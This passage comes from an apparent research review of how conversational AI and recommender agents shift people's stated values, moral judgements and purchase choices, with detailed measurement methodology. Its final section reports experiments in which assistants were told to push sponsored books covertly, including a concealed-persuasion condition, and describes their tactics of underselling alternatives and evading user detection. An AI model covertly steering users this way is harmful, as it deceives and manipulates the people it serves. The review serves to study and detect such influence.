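Ana might remember her first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Parallel forms, which measure the same thing with different items, reduce this risk. The PVQ-RR can be split into three such forms, because items 1–19, 20–38 and 39–57 each contain one portrait for every value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, 200 people completed one of these blocks on each of three occasions. The second occasion came after either a conversation with a chatbot or a fixed text written by AI, and the third came after one more task.

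Published reliability figures for the PVQ-RR assume three portraits per value, so the researchers first checked whether one block, a third of the questionnaire, was enough. They gave all 57 items to 100 other people. Group scores from a single block correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire, though some of that correlation is expected because the full questionnaire contains the block. Intraclass correlations are a stricter test because they measure how closely the blocks agree on the same person's score. They ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for a single block and from 0.85 to 0.94 for all three together. The two personal groups, which make up half of the axis, had the weakest figures.

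The portraits in some blocks were also easier to identify with than those in others. Average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between blocks. The study attributed shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 points to the chatbots, so careless assignment of blocks could have produced an apparent effect of similar size even if the chatbots had none. If everyone had answered an easier block after the conversation, they would all have seemed to move towards personal focus.

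Counterbalancing prevents this by varying the order. The researchers used six sequences that together placed every block and every task on every occasion, and assigned people to them in rotation within each condition. Fifty people per condition do not divide evenly into six sequences, so the statistical model also adjusted for block, task and sequence.

### Comparing changes with changes

When researchers have scores from before as well as after, they can also subtract the starting points as they compare a system with its baseline. *Deflecting the Value Compass* estimates

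$$\tau_{c,p} = (\mu_{c,p} - \mu_{c,1}) - (\mu_{B,p} - \mu_{B,1}),$$

where $\mu$ is the average axis score after adjustment, $c$ is a chatbot condition, $p$ is the second or third occasion, 1 is the first occasion and $B$ is the baseline group, which read the fixed text. The estimate is how much more the chatbot group changed than the baseline group did.

Suppose the coat shoppers, who moved from −0.93 to −0.67, used an agent, and a baseline group moved from −0.85 to −0.75. The agent group changed by 0.26 and the baseline group by 0.10, so $\tau$ is 0.16. Comparing only the later scores would have given 0.08, because the agent group happened to start 0.08 lower. Random assignment makes such gaps small on average, but it does not eliminate them in a study of ordinary size.

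The subtraction removes whatever affects both groups alike, but the estimate still contains anything that affects only the agent's users, including the agent's influence and some of the errors below.

### Errors that can pass for influence

**Test-retest noise.** People do not answer identically on two occasions even when nothing has happened to them. Axis scores in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had a standard deviation of 0.84 before the conversation. If scores from two blocks correlate at 0.76, the average agreement for single blocks, then the differences between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of

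$$0.84 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.76)} \approx 0.58$$

without any real change. A shift of 0.4 in Ana's own score would therefore mean very little. The remedy is to use averages over many people and many items. With two groups of 50, the same noise gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.32, meaning the smallest true difference that such a study would find 80% of the time. The study itself reported 0.37 for comparisons between two chatbots. Halving that number takes four times as many people, or considerably better measurement.

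**Regression to the mean** can look like an effect of the agent. A company might pick out the users who scored highest on caring about nature in January, measure them again in March and find lower scores. Some of them scored high in January partly by chance, so their scores would tend to fall even if their values stayed the same. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.76, people who start one point above average will on average be only 0.76 above it the second time, a fall of 0.24 without any influence from the agent. Researchers can avoid the problem by not choosing participants for their extreme scores, or by choosing them on one measurement and using a new one as the starting point. Where groups differ at the start, researchers can adjust for each person's first score. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports shifts of 0.38 to 0.45 after this adjustment, close to its main estimates.

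**Demand effects** arise when participants guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers told the 200 participants that the study concerned advice-giving and the assessment of language models, and revealed its actual purpose at the end, when participants could withdraw their data. The baseline group saw the same interface and label, "Thinking partner", so both groups had similar grounds for suspicion. A shop that tells customers it is checking whether its agent changes their values loses most of this protection. It could have an independent body send the questionnaire without mentioning the agent, or ask people afterwards what they thought the questions were for and separately analyse those who guessed correctly.

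Answering nineteen questions about values can prompt people to reflect on them, and earlier experiments found that such reflection can change the priorities people report. If the agent and baseline groups answer the same questionnaires, this effect cancels when the groups are compared, unless the first questionnaire also makes people more receptive to the agent. For example, someone who has just thought about achievement may pay more attention when the agent mentions client meetings. To test for this, researchers can give the first questionnaire to a random half of each group and check whether the later gap between agent and baseline is the same in both halves.

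Shopping agents have a version of this problem because asking about values is part of their function. *Deflecting the Value Compass* warns that a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly record what the conversation brought to mind. It suggests measuring values before the conversation, independently of the system, or again after a delay. Ana made her remark about clients one minute after the agent raised the subject, so it would meet none of these conditions.

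**Response shift** occurs when a person's understanding of the scale changes. Suppose Ana rates the portrait about caring for nature at 5. Her agent then explains how much water and dye go into a coat, and she realises that people who truly care for nature do far more than she does. She now answers 4 because her standard has risen, although she cares at least as much as before. A baseline group can't correct for this because its members never heard the explanation, and centring removes only a change that affects every item.

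Psychologists who compare countries study a related problem, called measurement invariance. They test whether the same items belong together in each group, whether the items are equally strongly tied to the value, and whether people who hold a value equally strongly give the same rating. Without the last condition, scalar invariance, averages may not be comparable, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* points out. Schwartz and Cieciuch confirmed the first two conditions for almost all values across their cultural groups, but did not expect to establish scalar invariance, which such complex questionnaires rarely meet. Even a perfect result across countries would not show that Ana reads a portrait the same way before and after her agent has talked to her at length about dye.

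Researchers can run the same tests across occasions, but the tests need identical items each time, and parallel forms deliberately change the items. As a compromise, researchers can repeat a few portraits on every form. They can also ask people to rate a fixed description of someone else, such as a woman who recycles but flies twice a year. If people rate her concern for nature lower than they did before, their standard has probably changed. Interviewers can also ask people to rate their earlier selves by their present standard, but this relies on memory, which later opinions tend to influence.

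### Sliders, written goals and coded conversations

Few shoppers will complete a 57-item questionnaire, even though 90% of respondents finish it within about eight minutes. Developers will therefore be tempted to use measures that fit into the product.

A slider labelled "sustainability" takes two seconds to set, and Ana can see and correct her own setting. But she has to rate an abstract word, as respondents did in Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that the older survey distinguished all ten original values in 30% of the samples studied, compared with 80% for the PVQ-RR, and that its average reliability was 0.61, compared with 0.77. The two questionnaires differ in other ways too, so abstract wording may explain only part of the gap. A slider is also typically a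 single item, so there are no other answers to average out a careless one. Because the slider controls what Ana sees, she may push it to the maximum to get rid of fast fashion, and the setting would then reflect the catalogue more than her values.

Sliders in a coat shop also measure what a person values in a coat, which is narrower than their values in general. Schwartz notes that a person's priorities in one setting can vary around their general ones, and that researchers can ask about a specific setting by rewording the instructions. A study of shopping agents would ideally measure both general and setting-specific priorities, because a change confined to Ana's coat shopping is less worrying than one that extends to the rest of her life.

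Letting people write goals in their own words avoids imposing categories on them, but the goals are hard to compare because what people write depends mostly on the topic. *Deflecting the Value Compass* mapped 200 pieces of written advice by meaning and found that the problem people were writing about accounted for 81% of the variation on the map, while their experimental condition accounted for 0.6%. Ana's goals for a coat and for a holiday would likewise differ, whatever the agent had done. The remedy is to ask the same question each time. People in the study also reused words from their conversations with the chatbot, so a goal phrased in the agent's vocabulary is weak evidence that the person's values have changed.

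A language model could instead score Ana's values from her conversations. This avoids any effect of asking her questions, and it works on old logs. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, favour developing such methods but regard current ones as weak approximations, tied to the context they come from. Someone who never mentions a concern may still have it. They also point out that attempts to turn psychological scales into automatic scores have a Western bias. Before relying on such scores, developers would need to compare them with questionnaire answers from the same people, hide from the scoring model which group and period a conversation came from, and check that the scores do not just reflect what the agent said.

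The questionnaire is still the best main measure for a claim about influence. The other measures are more useful between questionnaires, to help decide when to ask again.

### Measuring over months

One measurement before use and one after can miss most of what happens in between. The invented axis scores below are for one group that uses an agent for six months and another that shops without it.

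| | Start | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | −0.90 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| Without the agent | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| $\tau$ | | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

A study that stopped after one month would show a clear influence, but one that measured only at the start and at month six would show none. The 0.25 rise remaining in the agent's group at month six is drift, since the other group rose just as much.

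The second row changes because people's lives change. Over six months, some shoppers start a job, have a child or lose money, and their goals change as a result. Mitchell and colleagues criticise evaluations that treat a user's goals as fixed and any departure from the first profile as an error. A baseline group measured on the same dates shows how much change is ordinary over that period. This comparison works for averages because life events should be about equally common in both groups. It cannot show whether Ana's new interest in security comes from her agent or her new mortgage, but asking about major life events at each measurement would at least reveal the mortgage. Measuring people at least twice before they start using the agent would also show whether their goals were already changing.

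The timing of conversations matters as well as their number. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation, but it may signal a growing problem if it happens over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is similar. A study of values likewise needs to record the time between sessions and the delay between the last session and the questionnaire, since a questionnaire sent the next morning will miss an effect that fades within an hour.

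Participants drop out of long studies, and rarely at random. If people who dislike being nudged towards status brands stop using the agent in week two, the results from those who remain will make it look more influential, or more welcome, than it was. Researchers can correct for this by continuing to send the questionnaire to everyone assigned to the agent, including those who have stopped using it. Participants may also behave differently if they know that researchers are logging their conversations. The controlled studies of chatbot use that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks, whereas someone might keep a shopping agent for years. Company logs cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but researchers cannot establish what caused a change from logs alone.

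Frequent measurement can also use up the available questions. The PVQ-RR's three blocks of portraits are enough for three measurements without repeats, so a fourth has to reuse a block, preferably the oldest. Shorter questionnaires reduce the burden of each measurement. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers versions with 10 and 20 items, which reproduced the correlations of an older 40-item questionnaire in an evaluation sample of 29,143 people. This shows that the short versions can measure differences between people, but detecting a shift of a quarter of a point in the same people is harder. A sensible schedule might use a short form every month and a full one before the first conversation, at six months, and some weeks after people stop using the agent.

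## Experiments on people: how far values and attitudes move, and how long it lasts

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, whose questionnaire and scoring the previous section described, provides the most direct evidence that talking with a language model can change the values people state. The shift had largely gone by the next task. Other experiments measured something close to values, such as moral judgements, warmth towards political opponents, or whether people would rather take a problem to a chatbot or a person. A shift in moral judgements lasted at least two weeks.

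### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

The 200 US adults in *Deflecting the Value Compass* wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner in a city they both liked. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who paid half the household's rent and cared for a younger sibling had just signed a lease two hours away. All three set personal interests against obligations to others, the contrast that the personal-focus axis measures.

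Participants answered the values questionnaire after each piece of advice. AI was involved only in the second dilemma, which 50 people discussed with ChatGPT, 50 with Claude and 50 with Gemini, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers instructed all three models to help the person reason without recommending an action or advocating any value. A baseline group of 50 instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

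Compared with the baseline group, personal focus rose by 0.43 scale points among people who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Divided by the standard deviation before the conversation, these shifts are $d$ = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, about as large as those in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted particular values. All the groups started on the social side of the axis, and the three chatbot groups crossed to the personal side.

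Most of the movement was in self-enhancement, the group of values that contains achievement and power, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the baseline. The researchers suspect that the models passed on a Western, individualistic emphasis that earlier audits had found in their output, but the experiment did not test this. The amount of a model's language that participants reused did not explain how far their values moved.

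People moved in the same direction, but they did not become detectably more alike in how they ranked their values. By the third questionnaire, though not earlier, people in the chatbot groups differed less from one another in how sharply they separated their most and least important values than people in the baseline group did. An experiment of this size can detect changes in averages but miss changes in spread, so some convergence may have gone unnoticed.

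Participants' opinions of the assistant did not reliably predict how far they had shifted. They rated it on seven measures, including the quality of its answers, its likeability and how far they trusted it. Together the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in people's shifts, an amount that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.131). People who had only read the fixed text liked the assistant almost as much. A shop that surveyed Ana about her agent would therefore learn little about whether the agent had influenced her.

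After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the baseline group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. The gap closed partly because the baseline group's score rose by 0.11 points between the second and third questionnaires, which accounts for roughly a third of the change. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points over the same period. The third phase took only about six minutes and introduced a new dilemma, so the experiment does not show whether the effect ended because time passed or because the subject changed.

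Some of the original shift may also have come from extra thinking time rather than from the conversation. Participants in the chatbot groups spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the second dilemma, compared with 9.1 minutes in the baseline group, and thinking about a dilemma for longer might change which considerations seem important. A baseline group that spent the same time writing notes would have helped separate the two effects.

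The task was also unlike shopping, because participants advised strangers, had nothing at stake themselves and received no recommendations. An agent that helps Ana choose a coat could have a stronger effect because the decision is her own, or a weaker one because she knows what she wants. If the effect were similar, it could still matter despite being brief, since she might pay for the coat before it faded.

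### Repeated use and the preference for AI advice

Ana would talk to a shopping agent many times, and it would remember her. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied both features in a trial at Google DeepMind. They analysed 992 people who asked a language model for advice about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three versions:

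- **No personalisation.** The model knew nothing about the user at the start of each session.
- **Memory.** The model received summaries of the user's earlier sessions.
- **Survey.** The model received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the user had completed before the trial.

Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the model, found it more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate and became more willing to take its advice. These increases were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations per session. By the end, they were also more inclined to say it is acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, and especially to share intimate information with one.

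Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but the trial had no group that went without AI. The evidence is a trend over sessions, which also includes the effects of anything else that changed during the week, such as the daily topic and people's familiarity with the questions.

The evidence on personalisation is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants noticed it, rating the personalised models 0.67 to 0.79 standard deviations higher on how well the models seemed to know them. Yet personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the model, how much they thought they had disclosed, how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice or how much they regretted sharing information. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could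 have missed smaller effects.

A few differences did appear. The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although people in the memory group did not report disclosing more. This result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for testing many outcomes. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice. The memory group's model had nothing stored yet, so the cause may have been the extra instructions to personalise. At the end of the week, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation was.

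The trial therefore does not support the idea that memory alone makes people feel closer to an assistant, at least within five days. It did not measure values, and the model remembered only what users had told it. A shopping agent that infers that a user is interested in prestige and acts on that for a year could affect users quite differently.

Changes in where people go for advice also matter, because they affect how often an agent can influence a decision. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured such a change after a single conversation. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their preference. After five minutes of text chat, participants said which they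 would choose next time.

Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human, even though only the first group rated the AI conversation above the human one.

It would be easy to conclude that talking to an AI made people want more of it. The original choices suggest a different emphasis:

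| Assigned partner | People analysed | Chose an AI before the chat | Chose an AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 68% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then turned away from AI. They found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected. The two questions differed slightly in wording, and every group had a conversation, so we cannot tell from the figures exactly how much each partner contributed. But the figures do not show a large shift towards AI among people who used it once.

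A month of use produced a clearer change. Working with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose AI for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

| Topic of daily chats | Would choose AI: day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a human: day 1 | Day 28 |
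|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Daily use alone did not make people prefer AI for personal issues, since the group that discussed non-personal matters barely changed. What people talk about seems to matter at least as much as how often they talk. So a month of asking an agent about coats might do little to Ana's preference for discussing her marriage with friends, though it could well affect whom she asks about clothes.

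The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded those who skipped daily tasks or surveys or hardly used the chatbot, so the results describe only people who kept participating. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap, and differences in who dropped out may have contributed to it. The researchers still found a clear effect after adjusting for each person's first answer, but they could not adjust for every difference between the remaining participants.

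Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer AI at the end if it had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. But the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and someone who is already starting to like a chatbot will probably tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate.

### Persuasion with an assigned direction

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) was instructed to change people's minds, unlike the models in the studies above. The researchers analysed answers from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

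After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to move the rating towards the other half of the scale, arguing for leniency if the participant had answered above 5 and for strictness if the answer was below 5. For the other four, participants had a neutral conversation about topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

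| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Arguing for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effect lasted for two weeks, but there is little reason to think that it strengthened. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over that time, but their tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings. For leniency, the growth disappears when the ratings are compared with those after neutral conversations, because they fell by 0.47 points more both straight away and two weeks later.

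Regression to the mean is a more serious concern, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions chance alone would tend to move them. The table's figures for neutral conversations do not fully correct for this, because they combine people with high and low first ratings, whose errors largely cancel out. A closer comparison would be between people who started at 8 and talked to the persuasive chatbot and people who started at 8 and talked about cats. The problem should also be worse after two weeks, when fewer people remember the number they gave. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Repeating the experiment with the direction of persuasion chosen at random would show whether they are right.

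The experiment's design probably favoured persuasion. The researchers picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale with only moderate confidence, so many participants may not have had firm opinions about them. Judgements about how severely to punish each act, which the chatbot was not trying to change, moved much less consistently, and their overall shift had disappeared after two weeks.

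Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence for this is weak, since people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot making it. But these ratings, like those in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, suggest that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect influence.

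### Re-ranking a live feed

Only one experiment here changed a real recommender, and it involved no conversation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and could reorder the posts before displaying them.

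A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension either moved hostile posts down the feed or inserted extra ones at random positions for a week. Each version was compared with its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ordinary ranking. Under that ranking, hostile posts already made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

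Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

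Anger and sadness also changed by roughly four to five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but those differences were no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. The researchers did not test how long the change in partisan feeling lasted beyond the next day.

Few participants seem to have noticed the re-ranking. About three quarters said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. *Science* published the study in 2025, and Northeastern University's coverage at the time quotes co-author Chenyan Jia as saying that users could not notice the re-ranking.

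The result shows that a recommender can affect attitudes just by changing which posts people see and in what order, without asking or explaining anything. The language model only labelled posts, and a fixed rule decided where they went, so this was not an agentic recommender. Partisan warmth is also not one of Schwartz's values. The researchers asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but not in the final survey, so it is unknown whether the feed changed those values too.

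### Why one shift faded and another lasted

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect how long a change lasts.

| Study | Outcome | Baseline | Duration of use | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Value priorities | Fixed AI text on the same dilemma | One conversation of up to ten minutes | One task later, in the same session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness, disclosure, attitudes to advice | The same model without personal information | Five daily sessions of 15–20 minutes | End of the fifth session |
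| Shi and colleagues, single chat | Future choice of AI or a human stranger | Chat with a human stranger | Five minutes | Straight after |
| Shi and colleagues, with OpenAI | Choice of AI or a human for personal issues | Daily chats about non-personal matters | At least five minutes a day for 28 days | Day 28 |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | Neutral chats with a similar chatbot | Four persuasive chats of five minutes | 14–16 days later |
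| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the opposing party | X's ordinary ranking | Seven days | The next day |

Perhaps a neutral conversation changes only what is on people's minds, while arguments change what they think. *Deflecting the Value Compass* favours the first half of this explanation. Psychologists have found that an idea someone has just encountered briefly affects their next judgements. That would fit the shift in this experiment, which appeared after the conversation and had gone one task later. The experiment did not measure which ideas were on people's minds, so only the timing supports this account.

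Some outside evidence suggests that changes in values last longer when an intervention is designed to produce them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites an earlier experiment, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value benevolence more still had a detectable effect four weeks later. But the exercise also took longer than the AI conversations and required more effort from participants, so its purpose may not be why the effect lasted.

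Whether a change appears to last may depend as much on the questions as on the conversation. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so someone convinced by an argument about nepotism could remember it two weeks later and apply it again, or just remember their second rating. *Deflecting the Value Compass* changed both the dilemma and the questionnaire items between measurements, so a participant who had come to see the 23-year-old's lease differently had no chance to show it. The neutral conversations might have lastingly changed judgements about the dilemma itself. Neither experiment tested this, but the weaker effect on punishment in Hong Kong is consistent with it, since that result suggests that even directed persuasion had little effect beyond the question discussed.

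The studies also used different comparison groups. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the comparison group read about the same considerations, which removes whatever effect those considerations had by themselves. In Hong Kong, the comparison group chatted about an unrelated subject, so the measured effect of the persuasive conversation includes the effect of its arguments and facts. A fixed text with the same arguments might have produced an equally lasting change.

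Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots persuade durably because they tailor their arguments precisely. They point to earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days. Their own experiment had no human persuader or untailored argument for comparison, so it cannot test that explanation.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that a temporary shift can be hard to distinguish from compliance, where people change their answers to meet social demands but keep their original attitudes. A lasting shift makes compliance less likely, though still possible if participants remember what the researchers seemed to want.

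One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to a neutral conversation, a persuasive one or a fixed text with the same arguments. Two weeks later, everyone would judge both the original case and a new one. If the neutral conversation still affected judgments of the original case but not the new one, its effect would be lasting but narrow. If persuasion affected judgments of both cases, it would have changed something closer to a value.

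### Recommending agents over months

None of these experiments tests how a deployed agentic recommender affects stated values over months. The experiment that measured values consisted of one short conversation with no recommendations. The experiment on a real feed used an ordinary ranked list and lasted a week. The month-long study measured whom people wanted to talk to. No participants used an agent that asked what they wanted, stored their answers and chose products for them.

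The longest follow-up in this group of studies lasted a year, but it concerned problematic AI use rather than values or attitudes. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, returned to 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use in 2025, meaning use that they struggled to control and that interfered with their lives. What people used AI for accounted for more of this link than how often they used it. The researchers could not assign motives at random, so the link may reflect other differences between people. Neither group in the original experiment had reported a measurable increase in dependence over the five weeks, which suggests that some consequences take longer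 to appear than most experiments last.

The short experiments don't show what happens over repeated conversations. If each conversation moves Ana towards personal focus for ten minutes, a hundred conversations might have no lasting effect. The effects might also accumulate, because she buys something each time, the agent stores the purchase, and the stored profile shapes the next conversation. Or she might get used to the agent's emphasis and stop responding to it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* lists recurrence, fading with familiarity and accumulation as open questions, and none of the other experiments answers them for values.

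Answering these questions would take a large study. With the measurement noise estimated in the previous section, 50 people per group are enough to detect a shift of about 0.32 points on the personal-focus axis. Detecting a lasting shift of 0.1 points, roughly a quarter of the immediate effect, would take about 530 people per group who were still answering at the end. In the month-long study with OpenAI, 39% of those enrolled reached the final analysis. At that rate, a study would have to recruit nearly 1,400 people per group.

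## Steered choices, and whether explanations and labels reveal the steering

Choices are easier to measure than values, and a single shopping session can test whether an assistant can change what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with predictions and planned analyses recorded in advance. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each chose a book that they expected to receive afterwards. Assistants told to promote certain books were very good at it, and most participants did not notice the promotion.

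### The book-buying experiments

The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles. Each time a participant asked for something, the chat assistant retrieved five books, and the software marked one of them at random as sponsored. On the search page, it marked two in every ten. No publisher was paying. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they suited readers no better than the others on average, so about 20% of participants would have chosen one if the promotion had no effect.

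Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search placement.** A conventional search page put the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement.** An assistant showed the sponsored book first, with its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Persuasion.** The assistant wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
- **Persuasion with labels.** The assistant also promoted the sponsored book strongly, but participants received a warning beforehand, and a "Sponsored" label marked the book.
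- **Concealed persuasion.** The assistant had to persuade subtly enough that people would not suspect anything.

The researchers tested search placement, chat placement and open-ended persuasion on 1,209 people in January 2026, and the labelled and concealed versions on another 803 in February. Each chat participant talked to one of five models, assigned at random: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

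| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

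Chat by itself made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the two placement versions could easily be due to chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34.4 points. Concealment weakened the persuasion, but the share choosing a sponsored book was still about 21 points above the 20% expected by chance, half the excess without concealment. Within each version, differences between the five models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

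The transcripts suggest that the assistants steered readers by promoting sponsored books and underselling the alternatives. They described sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books, and linked them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats to the alternatives 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Underselling seems to have mattered more than praise. With the other tactics held equal, a conversation in which the assistant added caveats to every alternative and none to the sponsored book was about 21 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it treated the books alike. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and some readers may have prompted the caveats by asking about drawbacks.

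Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Checking an assistant's factual claims would therefore catch very little of this steering. To steer Ana toward one coat, her agent could call it "perfect for someone who hates waste" and call another "decent, though some people find it heavy", and both remarks might be true.

### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores, not the percentage of people who identified the sponsored book.

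Participants who noticed bias usually identified the right books. In the persuasion version, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, but only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, so the overall score was 17.9%. When the persuasion was concealed, the share reporting bias did not differ significantly from the share in the placement versions, so a company could not use customer complaints to tell whether its assistant was covertly pushing products.

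The figures for the labelled version are harder to interpret. Every participant was warned and shown labels, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may have known which books were sponsored but not considered disclosed promotion to be "bias", the word used in the question. The score of 35.1% therefore probably understates how many people could have identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not consider them when judging the assistant's advice.

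Participants also enjoyed the persuasive chat as much as the neutral one, rating both 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. As in the experiments on values and moral judgements, satisfaction ratings were a poor indicator of influence.

### Why a changed choice is not yet a changed value

An assistant can change a choice by changing what people believe about the options or by changing how much they care about each attribute. Suppose a reader scores novels by multiplying marks out of ten for pace and depth by a weight for each (invented numbers):

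| | Pace | Depth | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Sponsored novel B | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Novel A after the assistant calls it slow | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

With weights of 0.6 for pace and 0.4 for depth, the reader prefers A. If the assistant convinces the reader that A is slow, A's score drops to 5.6 and B wins, even though the reader cares about pace as much as before. B also wins if the assistant persuades the reader that depth matters more, without changing their opinion of either book. Only the change in weights resembles a change in values, and even that might apply only to this purchase. Salvi and colleagues recorded which book people took, so their results cannot distinguish between these two explanations. To do that, they would have needed to ask people what they wanted from a book, and about their broader values,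 before and after the session.

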